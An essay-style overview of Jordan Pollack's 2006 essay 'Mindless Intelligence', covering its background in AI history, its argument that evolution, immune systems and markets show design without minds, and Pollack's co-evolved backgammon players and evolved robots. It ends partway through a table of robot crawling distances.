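# Jordan Pollack's "Mindless Intelligence": the 2006 essay, its argument and how it has fared

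## The essay and the kind of AI it argued against

*Mindless Intelligence* (2006) is an essay by Jordan Pollack, a computer scientist at Brandeis University. Pollack argued that artificial intelligence had stalled because it was preoccupied with simulating the human mind, and that researchers could revive it by studying the intelligence in natural systems outside the mind. The essay appeared in the May–June 2006 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* (volume 21, number 3, pages 50–56), a magazine of the IEEE Computer Society.

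The index terms give some idea of which natural systems he meant. They include evolution, embryogenesis (the growth of an embryo), self-organization (the emergence of structure from interacting parts, without a designer or central controller) and autopoiesis (a living cell's continual production of its own components). Another term, "ectomental", looks like a coinage, and its Greek prefix suggests that it means "outside the mind".

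### An issue about the future

2006 was the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting in New Hampshire that gave artificial intelligence its name. James Hendler, the magazine's editor in chief and one of the inventors of the Semantic Web (a scheme for putting data on the web in a form that programs can process), marked it with a special issue. Hendler (2006) explained in *Introducing the Future of AI* that the magazine had invited well-known AI scientists to speculate about where the field was headed and how it might get there. He had at first thought of a retrospective, as several other journals had. He wrote in his opening paragraphs, reproduced on the Lifeboat Foundation's page *Dr. James A. Hendler*, that he decided against it because he preferred the excitement of the early days, before anyone had talked of an "AI winter". He also called it foolish that a recent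 symposium had taken the title "What Went Wrong and Why?" Pollack answers that question in the first sentence of his abstract.

Pollack's essay was one of five long articles in its issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, each seven to eleven pages, according to the contents list at researchr. Senior researchers wrote the other four. Oliver Selfridge, who had been at Dartmouth in 1956, wrote about learning, Raj Reddy about robots in the service of society, Luc Steels about how embodied agents come to share signs, and Edwina Rissland about similarity. David Waltz also looked to biology, in a shorter piece on evolution, sociobiology and the future of AI. The theme of the magazine's previous issue was self-organization, with articles on wasp colonies and collective construction. These articles count somewhat against the picture of a field interested only in the human mind.

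*21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003), published in the same magazine three years before Pollack's essay, described AI's history as one of recovery. Early successes with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, had filled the conferences by the mid-1980s and set off a boom in North American start-ups. Expectations ran far ahead of the technology and the boom collapsed, but Menzies thought that by the new century AI had many reasons to be proud. He was right if AI is judged by whether it produced useful software. Pollack's complaint that AI had stalled makes more sense if the field is judged by its ambition of 1956, which nobody in 2006 was close to meeting.

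### Rules and where they break

Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, quotes the founding conjecture from the workshop's proposal, which was that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The conjecture does not specify human intelligence, so taken literally it would cover an ant colony as well as a chess player. Moor adds that the participants did not agree on a method or a general theory.

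Much of the next three decades went to symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit symbols and hand-written rules for manipulating them. Some of its founders took the human mind as their model. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud while solving logic puzzles, then compared the transcripts with the steps of their own program. Pollack's target can be called mind-centred AI, meaning research that tries to simulate the human mind. It overlaps with symbolic AI, but the two are not the same. An expert system may encode a lot of medical knowledge without modelling how doctors think, and some psychologists of the 1980s simulated the mind without any hand-written rules.

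A small example comes from *Rudolph's Cud* (2006), a software designer's account of that summer's annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The director of Cyc, a project that had been trying for more than twenty years to write down human common sense by hand, gave a demonstration there. The director typed in one new fact, that Rudolph is a reindeer. The program already contained the general statement that reindeer are ruminants. It matched the new fact against that statement, replaced "reindeer" with "Rudolph", and derived that Rudolph is a ruminant.

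The method's great merit is that each step is valid and anyone can inspect it. But Rudolph, a character in a Christmas song, flies. If the program also has a rule that no ruminant flies, it must either reject a well-known fact about Rudolph or store a contradiction, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A programmer can add an exception for fictional animals, but fictional reindeer still have four legs and antlers, so someone has to specify which facts carry over into the story. Researchers in symbolic AI knew about this problem. From about 1980 logicians developed systems in which a program could withdraw a conclusion on learning more, and Cyc's engineers divided its knowledge into separate contexts so that facts about the song would not contradict facts about zoology. These repairs work for exceptions that someone has foreseen.

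The labour was also enormous. The director counted a million terms in Cyc, 100,000 relationships between them and 10,000 further assertions about those. He estimated that this was about a tenth of what it needed. The blogger found the fraction absurd, since nobody can measure progress towards a total they can't define. He had a point, though the director may have meant it only as an engineer's guess about the work remaining.

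Narrow programs avoided the problem of common sense by staying within one subject, but they failed at the edge of that subject. Dr. Dobb's Journal (2007), a programmers' magazine, quoted a researcher's example in which the best diagnostic software cannot interpret a patient who describes his symptoms as "drops rather than drips". A rule that begins "if the nose drips" applies only when the input matches its condition, and a near-synonym does not match unless someone has listed it.

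### What neural networks offered in 2006

An artificial neural network is made of simple units rather than a list of conditions. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. To train the network, a researcher shows it an example, compares its output with the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of examples, the weights hold whatever the network has learned, without anyone having written a rule. A rule doesn't apply at all when its conditions aren't met, but a network's performance degrades gradually. A smudged 7, for example, still resembles the other 7s closely enough to push the sum the right way. A word that never occurred in training would make the network fail, just as "drops" makes the diagnostic program fail, but this can be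 fixed by training on more examples instead of having an expert rewrite the rules.

By 2006 networks of this kind had been reading handwritten digits on bank cheques for years. Most had few layers, since deeper ones were hard to train, and many specialists in machine learning had moved to other statistical methods. Deep learning's success was still some years away. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had also raised an objection of principle in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because the two sentences put the same parts in different places. A symbolic program is built with such parts and places. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that a network had them, unless it was merely a symbolic program built out of unusual hardware.

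Pollack worked in this area early in his career. In 1985, he and Waltz built networks for interpreting sentences such as "The astronomer married the star". "Astronomer" strengthens the node for a star in the sky, "married" strengthens the node for a person, and the two nodes inhibit each other. The network at first favours the star in the sky, then settles on the film star.

In his 1987 doctoral thesis, Pollack showed that a neural network could simulate a Turing machine, the idealized computer with an endless tape of symbols that defines what any computer can calculate. The network stores the tape as two numbers, one for each side of the reading head. The symbols on each side become the digits of a binary fraction, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.1011. Doubling the number moves its first digit in front of the point, where a unit with a threshold can read it, and halving the number makes room for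 a new digit. A finite set of units is enough to control both numbers. The construction needs numbers of unlimited precision, which no physical device has. Pollack also set the weights himself, so the result left open what a network can learn.

In a 1990 paper on learning, Pollack trained a network to compress two lists of numbers into one list of the same length as either, and then to recover both. Because the compressed list is the same length as each input, the network can take that list as an input again. It can combine "loves" with "Mary", then combine the result with "John", and so encode a whole sentence tree as one short list of numbers. This was a direct reply to the worry about parts and places, though only on a small scale.

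All three pieces of work concern language or logic, so Pollack had himself worked on the human side of the line he drew in 2006. His later work moved away from it. His Brandeis laboratory builds complex machine organizations from simple components "with minimal human design effort", according to its web page, *DEMO Dynamical & Evolutionary Machine Organization*. It uses recurrent networks (networks whose output feeds back into them), dynamical systems and evolutionary computation, in which a program makes many variants of a design, keeps those that score best and varies them again. On his faculty page, *Prof. Jordan B. Pollack*, he places the laboratory in artificial life, which Bedau's *Artificial life* defines as the attempt to understand the general properties of living systems by synthesizing life-like behaviour in software, hardware and biochemicals. His own question there is how nature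 can "design" (his quotation marks) complicated machinery. The laboratory's best-known answer, a set of robots whose bodies were produced by an evolutionary program, was front-page news in August 2000, according to Edge's profile *Jordan Pollack*.

### The nearest forerunner

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued against putting human reasoning first fifteen years earlier, in two papers of 1991. *Intelligence Without Representation* bases the argument on the timing of evolution. Single-celled life is some 3.5 billion years old and insects about 450 million, while writing is only about five thousand. Nearly all of evolution's time went into moving about and sensing the world well enough to survive. Brooks inferred that this must be the hard part, and that reasoning and language should be fairly simple once it is in place. The inference is shaky,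 since a long delay may also mean that a step was improbable, but it led him to a research programme of building complete artificial creatures, starting with simple ones.

In the companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that the standard design of computers had shaped researchers' models of thought, and that intelligence in biological systems is completely different. His alternative was a robot with no central model of the world and no central planner. In one early machine, the lowest layer of control only kept the robot from hitting things. A second layer chose a new heading about every ten seconds. A third picked out distant places and steered towards them, overriding the second when necessary. Each layer connected sensors directly to motors. To an observer, the robot seemed to explore purposefully, although no part of it held a plan for doing so.

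The philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied the same year that this might be enough for an earwig, but that much of what people do depends on concepts, which let them think about things that are not in front of them. The objection also applies to Pollack, because anyone who proposes to leave the mind aside has to explain how a system without one could do the things that only minds seem to do.

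Pollack differs from Brooks mainly in who does the designing. Brooks's engineers devised each layer, debugged it on the robot and then added the next. Pollack wanted to automate the design process too. Bongard (2013) draws the same distinction between mainstream robotics, which looks for better behaviour in a given robot, and his own field, evolutionary robotics, whose long-term goal is an algorithm that generates robots. Pollack's group extended this approach to assembly. Several of the joint papers on John Rieffel's page *Jordan Pollack* are about evolving an object together with the plans for assembling it.

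The contrast is somewhat too sharp. As early as 1990, a six-legged robot in Brooks's laboratory learned to coordinate its legs, and Brooks wrote soon afterwards about evolving robot programs, so hand design was more his usual method than a principle he held. Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, count behaviour-based robots like his as one of their field's three sources, along with neural networks and evolutionary algorithms.

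Pollack and Brooks disagreed strongly, though, about whether AI should take humans as its model. Pollack's 2006 essay advised against it, whereas Brooks was already building humanoids by the late 1990s. In *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (1998), Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues said they chose humans because no other existing system is universally accepted as intelligent. They drew on cognitive science and neuroscience to copy humans.

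### Reception

The essay seems to have drawn little response. Library catalogues and indexes list it, but no published reply is known. Brandeis's record of it shows only 38 views, though this is a weak measure because most readers would have read it in the magazine. Similar ideas were circulating without Pollack. Two months after the essay appeared, the blogger who had watched the Cyc demonstration concluded, without mentioning it, that "complexity evolves", and that thinking machines would come from releasing very primitive artificial creatures into fast-running artificial worlds and leaving them to solve their own problems.

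## The argument from evolution, immune systems and markets

Pollack's essay doesn't seem to be freely available, but he gave much of the reasoning elsewhere. In *Software Is a Cultural Solvent*, an interview for the website Edge, Pollack (2001) compared the complexity of software with that of living things. *AI Will Arise* (Pollack, 2007), a short piece for the same site, comes closest to a full statement. Together with the 2006 essay's abstract and index terms, these texts suggest the following argument. Natural processes without minds solve design problems that defeat human engineers, and doing so counts as intelligence. Minds are themselves products of such a process and are far too complex for anyone to build by hand, so AI should study and engineer the process.

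Pollack took his examples mostly from evolution. The essay's index terms include neither immune systems nor markets, although Pollack writes on his faculty page of "self-interested learners" and of designs that win "the economic game". Immune systems and markets are still worth examining, because a claim about mindless processes in general should hold for more than one of them. All three fit Bedau's (2003) description of a complex adaptive system, in which many elements interact and adaptation or learning keeps changing the rules that govern them.

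### Variation and selection

Evolution requires organisms that differ from one another, offspring that inherit some of the differences, and an environment in which some variants leave more offspring than others. The successful variants become more common, copying errors add new differences, and the cycle repeats, all without any need for foresight.

A toy problem shows how much this can achieve. Suppose the task is to find one particular string of twenty ones and zeros. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible strings, so random guessing takes about a million tries on average. Now let a program start from any string, flip one randomly chosen bit, and keep the change only if it makes more bits correct. While k bits are still wrong, a flip has a k/20 chance of hitting one of them, so the next improvement takes 20/k tries on average. From the worst possible start, with every bit wrong, the total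 is

20 × (1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 72 tries.

Mutation in DNA is less regular. If each bit has an independent one-in-twenty chance of flipping, some tries change nothing and others correct one bit but make another wrong. Even so, a program starting from a random string needs only about 130 tries.

This depends on how the program is scored. If it gets credit only for the complete string, repairing a bit earns no more than spoiling one, so the program wanders at random and the average goes back up to about a million. Selection therefore beats guessing only where there is a series of useful stages on the way to a full solution. Biologists since Darwin have argued that there often is. For example, a patch of light-sensitive skin is useful to an animal, and a patch that has sunk into a cup is more useful because it also shows which way the light is coming from.

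The toy also has a target, which the programmer put there. Biological evolution has none, so it is a little odd to say that it solves design problems. Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT, made this point in his 1996 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He said that evolution had no problem to solve and was only trying out variations, and that the "problem" becomes visible afterwards, when one of them turns out to be an advantage.

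Davis also thought nature was sometimes a lousy engineer. A diver who breathes hard before going under gets rid of most of the carbon dioxide in the blood but adds hardly any oxygen, because the blood was already nearly full of it. The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide, so the diver can black out without feeling short of air. Davis expected the mind to be full of poor designs like this. He called the mind "a 400,000-year-old legacy application" and doubted that researchers would find much elegance in it.

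Davis was president of the field's main American society when he told its members, ten years before Pollack's essay, to take evolution seriously and to look at the intelligence of animals. He wanted AI to explore many possible kinds of intelligence, including thinking in pictures, but unlike Pollack he did not propose using evolution to design them. Pollack's programme also needs an answer to a question Davis asked: if intelligence arises unexpectedly from the interaction of simple parts, how can anyone produce a particular kind of it on purpose?

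### Antibodies

A vertebrate's immune system carries out variation and selection inside one body, within weeks. Each B cell, a type of white blood cell, carries receptors of a particular shape. The body makes these receptors by shuffling gene segments at random, so it has an enormous variety of them before it meets a germ. When a germ arrives, the few B cells whose receptors happen to bind it begin to multiply. As they do, their antibody genes mutate roughly a million times faster than ordinary genes. Cells whose new receptors bind the germ more tightly get more of the signals they need to survive, and the others mostly die. After several rounds, the antibodies may bind ten or a hundred times better than the first ones. Some of the cells survive for years, which is why a second infection with the same germ is usually milder.

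No cell holds a description of the germ, and the body can make antibodies against synthetic chemicals that no ancestor encountered. The process works quickly because cells whose antibodies bind slightly better are slightly more likely to survive, much as each correct bit earns credit in the toy problem.

*The Evolving Mind* (1993) disputed that selection could explain all this. It argued that an antibody's surroundings include other antibodies, and that the immune system's memory of past infections depends on how the whole system organizes itself. The theory behind this view, that antibodies regulate one another in a network, has since lost most of its support among immunologists, who attribute memory mainly to the long-lived cells. A weaker version of the objection survives, which is that selection here depends on other complex mechanisms that are themselves a product of much slower evolution.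 Random shuffling also produces receptors that attack the body's own tissue, and these mechanisms have to eliminate or silence the cells that carry them.

Computer scientists have borrowed ideas from immune systems to write programs that detect intrusions or faults. *Biological Inspiration for Artificial Immune Systems* (2010) criticizes this work for copying almost nothing but the antibody system of vertebrates, and compares that narrowness with early AI's focus on the human mind and symbols. Plants and invertebrates, which make up most of life, have no antibody system but resist disease well enough. Pollack makes the same complaint about AI, and its recurrence here suggests that researchers can fixate on the most impressive example even in a field that takes its ideas from nature.

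### Prices

Markets adjust through prices. Suppose frost destroys much of a coffee harvest. Buyers compete for what is left, and the price rises. Some buyers switch to tea, while growers elsewhere ship more coffee because it now sells for more. Consumption falls and supply recovers without anyone planning it, and most of the people who adjust don't need to know about the frost. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument in 1945.

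One objection is that traders have minds. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published an experiment that measured how much those minds contribute. They set up an auction in which buyers and sellers could call out prices at any time. Each buyer had a maximum value for a unit, and each seller had a cost. Gode and Sunder then replaced the people with programs that named random prices but could not trade at a loss. They measured efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest total possible. These programs averaged about 99%, compared with about 98% for human traders. Without the restriction on losses, the programs did much worse, achieving less than half of the possible gain in one of the five markets.

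So the rules of this auction produced nearly all of its efficiency. But a market can be efficient even when its prices are badly wrong. If a buyer values something at $10 and it costs the seller $4, the total gain is $6 at any price in between. In 1997, Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten, at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, showed that random traders come close on average to the price economic theory predicts only when the supply and demand curves are roughly mirror images. With other curves, the average price is off in a predictable direction. Cliff and Bruten then gave each program a simple rule for raising or lowering its profit margin in response to recent offers and trades, and prices settled near the predicted level. The traders needed to adapt a little, but this took far less than human thought.

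Real markets match buyers with sellers, but they also generate new products, which people use their minds to invent. Weimer (2024) treats market orders, like language, as dependent on the human habit of storing memory outside the individual brain, where others can look it up. On this view, a market is not contained in any one mind but still needs minds to run, so it is a poor example of the mindless intelligence Pollack describes.

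People also disagree about how well prices coordinate. In an exchange on Big Think with the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, the interviewer pointed out that the human body needs eight separately varying signals just to allocate blood sugar, whereas an economy relies on price for nearly everything. He complained that markets invest in lifestyle drugs and neglect failing antibiotics. Wilson thought the comparison with an organism showed that Hayek was partly right, because an organism's internal processes are distributed, and partly wrong, because natural selection produced every one of them. The neglect of antibiotics looks like the toy problem's trouble with scoring. A market rewards whatever people will pay for, so it can supply that very well while leaving more important needs unmet.

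### Competence without comprehension

Whether any of this is intelligence depends on what the word means. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, the philosopher Dennett (1995) recalls a video of the roboticist Maja Mataric's robots moving around her laboratory together. "They're flocking, but that's not what they think they're doing," Mataric remarked. Each robot reacted to its neighbours, and none contained any representation of a flock. Dennett later called this competence without comprehension and considered it the normal condition of living things. He thought comprehension builds up by degrees from many small competences rather than being a separate ingredient.

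If intelligence means competence, evolution has a great deal of it. *Intelligence as information processing* (2021) takes this view, arguing that plants, swarms, bacterial colonies and societies show intelligence without brains. In a talk abstract, *Of Swarms and Slimes*, Garnier notes that brains are not even the dominant form of biological intelligence by biomass. If intelligence means understanding, none of these systems is intelligent, and Pollack's title is a contradiction in terms.

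Asking what these processes can't do is a more useful test. Davis listed four behaviours that researchers commonly use to distinguish intelligence from instinct: prediction, response to change, intentional action and reasoning. Evolution responds to change, though slowly, but it doesn't predict. An engineer can reject a bad bridge on paper, whereas evolution eliminates a bad variant only after producing it. This difference in ability is large whether or not we call evolution intelligent, and it is a reason to want minds as well as mindless processes.

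Pollack's own earlier work complicates the question. In the interview, he described a 1991 paper in which he and John Kolen examined whether an observer can infer the power of a machine's internal computation by watching it operate. They concluded that the observer's choices affect how complex the computation appears. An observer's choices may also affect whether something appears to be solving a problem. For example, someone who describes a river as finding the shortest way to the sea attributes to it a problem that it doesn't have.

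But Pollack's advice doesn't depend on calling evolution intelligent. If evolution can produce minds, engineers have a good reason to study it even if it isn't intelligent itself. Calling it intelligent adds the suggestion that mindless systems might do directly what minds do. Hayes (2012) asked much the same question about computers, and only experiments can answer it: would AI create mindlike machines, or show how much a mindless machine can do?

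### The process and its product

The least controversial part of the argument is that evolution produced minds. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, records general agreement that evolution is the only process known to have led to robust general intelligence.

Evolution has no model of anything, yet it has produced animals that model their surroundings. A rat learns the layout of a maze, and cells in its brain fire according to where it is, much like a map. When an experimenter blocks the usual route, the rat can often find another. We therefore can't infer that a mind has no central model of the world or planner just because the process that produced it has none. Brooks's robots showed that some useful behaviour needs no central model, but that is little evidence about other behaviour.

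In his 2007 piece Pollack mostly avoided this mistake, since he expected the process to lead eventually to sentient machines. In 2001, though, he also made a claim about the product, saying that the picture of the brain as hardware and the mind as software was "influential but it's ultimately wrong", because serial programs working on discrete data structures don't capture the richness of natural systems. He still thought that nature computes, but wanted a broader idea of computation that included chaotic systems and fractals. He may have been right about brains, but finding out requires examining them, and in 2007 he advised AI researchers against concentrating on that.

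Copying a product also doesn't always require copying the process that produced it. In the 1950s surgeons began using machines that did the work of the heart and lungs during an operation. The engineers who built them had to know what a heart does, but not how hearts evolved. Pollack would reply that a mind is too complex to copy this way.

### Ten million lines and ten billion

In 2001 Pollack estimated that complexity in lines of code. He said the biggest programs anyone could build had about ten million lines, while a creature, an ecosystem or a brain had the complexity of about ten billion. By 2007 he had raised the limit for software to between ten and a hundred million lines, and the estimate for a sentient animal's mind to tens of billions. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier saw a similar limit. Sky Lemon quotes him in *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development* as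 saying that without a different way of creating software, nobody would write programs bigger than about ten million lines, however fast processors became.

There is good reason to expect some limit to a program's size, because a program with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts that might interfere. A thousand times as many parts means about a million times as many pairs. Engineers reduce the interference by dividing programs into modules that communicate only in agreed ways, and they have had more success than Pollack expected. Windows was already well past ten million lines when he gave the interview, and in 2015 Google reported that its shared store of code held about two billion. Google's lines belong to thousands of separate programs, so there may still be a limit on a single program, but nobody has found it.

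The larger number is even weaker. Pollack compared the tens of billions of lines to the tens of billions of cells in a body, but a human body has around thirty trillion cells (the brain alone has some 86 billion neurons). A cell is also not much like a line of code, since nearly all of a body's cells carry copies of the same genome. The genome is a fairer comparison. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or some 750 megabytes. At thirty characters a line, that equals a program of 25 million lines, well within the range Pollack thought human engineers could manage.

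This undermines his arithmetic but supports his conclusion. The genome can be so short because it doesn't describe the finished animal. A fertilized egg divides, the new cells exchange chemical signals, and each cell switches genes on or off according to the signals it receives. The resulting brain then learns from experience. Embryogenesis shows that growing a complex thing, rather than specifying it in full, lets a fairly short set of instructions produce something far more complicated than itself. In *Evolution and Intelligence Inversion and a Positive Feedback Spiral*, Levin makes the further, speculative claim that there are deep symmetries between the way a body constructs itself and the way a mind does. He mentions that Alan Turing wrote about both embryos and intelligence.

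The opposition between building and evolving is also less clear than Pollack suggested. Dennett, too, thought top-down design was worse than evolution at producing complex behaviour. His example was a lift controller, whose designer has to specify every response. Plato and the Nerd's *Top Down Intelligent Design* objects that digital technology also evolves. People keep and improve the software that rewards them, so programs and their users develop together in a kind of symbiosis, and many rival programs die out. Programmers have foresight that natural mutation lacks, but a large program has usually been revised for years by people who never saw the original plan, so no one person designed it.

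### Copying evolution

The most practical objection to Pollack's proposal is that evolution took more than three billion years to produce human beings. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that repeating the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history would take about 10^41 arithmetic operations. A supercomputer performing 10^18 operations a second would need around three million billion years.

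An engineer would not have to repeat all of evolution to produce intelligence. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and most of it acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. An engineer can reward intelligent behaviour directly and run through generations in seconds. But the computation needed could also be greater than the estimate. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that any beings who ask how they came to exist will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, even if it fails to do so on nearly every other. Our own existence is therefore little evidence of how often evolution produces intelligence.

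Researchers also disagree about which parts of evolution to copy. At the 2021 workshop, Risto Miikkulainen, who works on evolving neural networks, argued that evolution's constraints are a key driver of intelligent behaviour and that researchers should reproduce them when evolving artificial agents. Mirta Galesic valued the constraints more as a way to understand what intelligence is. In the abstract for Carleton College's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of (Co)evolution* (2025), the biologist Luis Zaman writes that evolutionary computing has had decades of success but has yet to achieve the full complexity and creativity of biology. He thinks ecological interactions and the contest between hosts and parasites supply much of what is missing.

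Pollack wanted an "open-ended" evolutionary process, one that keeps producing new kinds of structure instead of stopping when it reaches a goal, and he wanted it to run in a medium capable of any computation. He never claimed that existing evolutionary programs were enough. In 2001 he compared the process he wanted to a chemical reaction that uses up energy and leaves structure behind, with computer time taking the place of energy: "How can a computer program write itself simply by wasting computer time?" He knew that the medium was an obstacle. He said that random mixtures of organic chemicals do all sorts of things, while random strings of machine code are 99.9% useless.

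More recent experiments suggest that the obstacle is smaller than it looked. Harvard Law School's *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), which announces a talk about a book by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, says that artificial-life experiments now let people watch life emerge from randomness. In his group's best-known experiment, a computer repeatedly joins pairs of short random programs, runs them and separates them again. Almost nothing happens at first, but after millions of these encounters, programs that copy themselves appear and take over. Nobody wrote these programs or rewarded copying, although they are still a very long way from minds.

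## Pollack's evolved programs and robots, and how dangerous he thought them

Pollack's laboratory gave its evolving programs specific tasks, unlike the self-copying programs in Agüera y Arcas's experiment, which had none. The laboratory's two best-known experiments produced a backgammon player and a set of crawling robots.

### Backgammon by trial and error

Backgammon is a game in which two players race their pieces around a board by rolling dice, and each can send back an opponent's piece that stands alone. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained a neural network to play it by having the network play against itself. His method, temporal-difference learning, has the network estimate its chance of winning at each position, then shifts that estimate towards the one it makes a move later, when more is known. An improved version, TD-Gammon, became one of the best players in the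 world.

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), Pollack and Blair suspected that Tesauro's learning method had contributed less to his program's success than self-play and the game of backgammon itself. To test this, they kept the self-play and replaced the method with about the crudest one available.

Their network had 197 inputs describing the board, 20 units in the middle and one output that scored the position, with 3,980 weights in all. The program scored the position that each legal move would lead to and played the move with the highest score. Every weight started at zero, so at first every position got the same score.

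In each generation the program copied the current champion and added a little random noise to the weights, which produced a challenger. The two then played four games in pairs. Within a pair they swapped sides and reused the same dice rolls, so that some of the luck cancelled out. If the challenger won at least three games, the program moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's:

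new champion = 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger

In a first version, the challenger replaced the champion outright. Play improved quickly and then declined to a mediocre level, because a short match is a poor test of which of two similar players is better. If two equal players play four independent games, each has a 5/16 (31%) chance of winning three or more. A lucky novice could therefore wipe out everything the champion had learned. With a 5% shift, one lucky win does little damage. Pollack and Blair also raised the requirement to five wins out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000. An equal player would meet these requirements by luck about 11% and 3.5% of the time, respectively.

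After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. The best player Pollack's team evolved won about 45%. The procedure included no advice about strategy and did not work out which moves had lost a game.

Challengers won more often as time went on, though one might expect a random change to help less often as the champion improves. Pollack and Blair tested a thousand random variants at each of several distances from three champions, and the variants of the later champions did better. Their explanation was that a small change to a competent player alters only a few of its moves, and some of those alterations exploit a weakness. They also mentioned a less flattering possibility, that a few games aren't enough to tell expert players apart.

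They also tested how much self-play contributed by training some players against a fixed opponent, taken from generation 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of the original run. Players facing the weak opponent learned fast and then slowed down, since they were soon winning most games, while those facing the strong one hardly learned at first. Players trained against the current champion did better than all of these, because they always faced an opponent near their own level. This is the advantage of co-evolution, in which each competitor's success depends on competitors that are also changing.

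The process had no understanding of backgammon, and it needed human adjustment to become reliable. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with the same settings, only one of the ten players was competitive. They worked out that the matches were becoming stricter too early, so they made the program delay the stricter matches until challengers were winning more than 15% of the time. All ten players were then competitive.

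### Tesauro's objection

Pollack and Blair claimed that their players had come close to Tesauro's 1992 results. They had no access to his networks, so they inferred this from the programs that each side had played against. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) reported a direct test, in which his 1992 network with the same number of middle units won nearly 56% of 10,000 games against Pubeval. Pollack and Blair's players had won 40–45%. He estimated the gap at roughly 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

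He also had an explanation. Pubeval scores a position by adding up separate contributions from the pieces on each point of the board, but the value of a piece often depends on where the others are. For example, six points held in a row form a wall that no opposing piece can jump, so they are worth much more together than separately. A network with middle units can represent such combinations only if its weights grow large enough, because with small weights each unit's response is nearly a straight line and the whole network can do little more than add. Tesauro repeated the experiment, reached 41% at best, and found that the weights were still very small when improvement stopped.

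Tesauro's measurement showed that Pollack and Blair's crude method was much worse than temporal-difference learning. This weakens their conclusion that temporal-difference learning was not essential to TD-Gammon's success, since it seems to have found structure that their method missed. But Tesauro called it surprising that their method worked at all, with thousands of weights changing at random and only one champion at a time, and he thought it deserved further study.

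### Mediocre stable states

Self-play had a poor record before Tesauro, and Pollack and Blair wanted to know why backgammon was an exception. They described learning as a second game, played between a teacher who looks for a student's weaknesses and a student who wants to avoid correction. In self-play the learner takes both parts. The two sides can then settle into an arrangement that suits both but teaches them nothing, such as always drawing, playing the same few openings, or taking turns to lose on purpose. Pollack and Blair called this a mediocre stable state. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. They saw the same thing in schools, when students give good evaluations to a teacher who doesn't ask hard questions.

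Backgammon makes these arrangements difficult because it has no draws and the dice keep pushing play into unfamiliar positions. To measure how long a game's outcome stays uncertain, Pollack and Blair replayed positions from their best network's games 200 times each. As long as the two sides' pieces still had to pass each other, the chance of winning mostly stayed between about 15% and 85%. An early mistake therefore seldom decides the game, and a network can still learn from later moves.

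Pollack and Sevan Ficici, a member of his laboratory, studied the problem in another 1998 paper. They evolved programs that produced strings of bits, alongside two populations of programs that tried to predict the next bit. The producers earned points for being predictable to one population and unpredictable to the other. Small changes in these rules determined whether the populations kept improving or stalled.

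This is a serious difficulty for Pollack's programme. He wanted evolution to supply its own challenges so that people wouldn't have to, but in these experiments its ability to do so depended on details of a game that people had designed or chosen. He didn't claim to have solved this problem. When the International Society for Artificial Life gave him a lifetime achievement award in 2017, he responded that "simulating life is harder than it looks" (Goodman, *Computer Scientist Pollack Given Lifetime Achievement Award*).

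### Robots that a program designed

The robots are better evidence that a mindless process can design, because they had to work outside the computer. Karl Sims had evolved virtual creatures with bodies and brains in 1994, but they existed only in simulation. A few years later, Pollack and his student Pablo Funes evolved Lego structures, which people had to assemble by hand. In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000), Lipson and Pollack connected an evolutionary program to a 3D printer.

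Each simulated robot consisted of bars joined at their ends, artificial neurons, and actuators, which let a neuron lengthen or shorten a bar. A mutation could change a bar's length or the strength of a connection between neurons. More rarely, it could add or remove a part, split a bar in two, or attach a neuron to a bar. The robots had no sensors, so they could repeat a pattern of movement but not react to anything.

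The program began with 200 empty robots, with no bars or neurons. It scored each robot by how far its centre of mass moved over twelve cycles of its neural network, and robots that moved further were more likely to be copied with mutations. A run lasted 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 trials. For the first few dozen generations nothing moved. A robot needs a neuron with a changing output, attached to a bar, before it can move, and the score gave no credit for having only some of these parts. Once a robot did move, selection could favour it over the others.

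The resulting robots typically had about 20 parts. Some pushed themselves along like a ratchet and others shuffled sideways like crabs. One was symmetrical, although the program neither required symmetry nor rewarded it directly. Lipson and Pollack suggested that a symmetrical robot tends to go straight and so ends up further away.

They printed three of the robots and measured how far each crawled. The printed versions were smaller than the simulated ones, so the measured distances here are adjusted for size.

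| Robot | Simulated distance (cm) | Measured distance (cm) | Measured as share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 27% |

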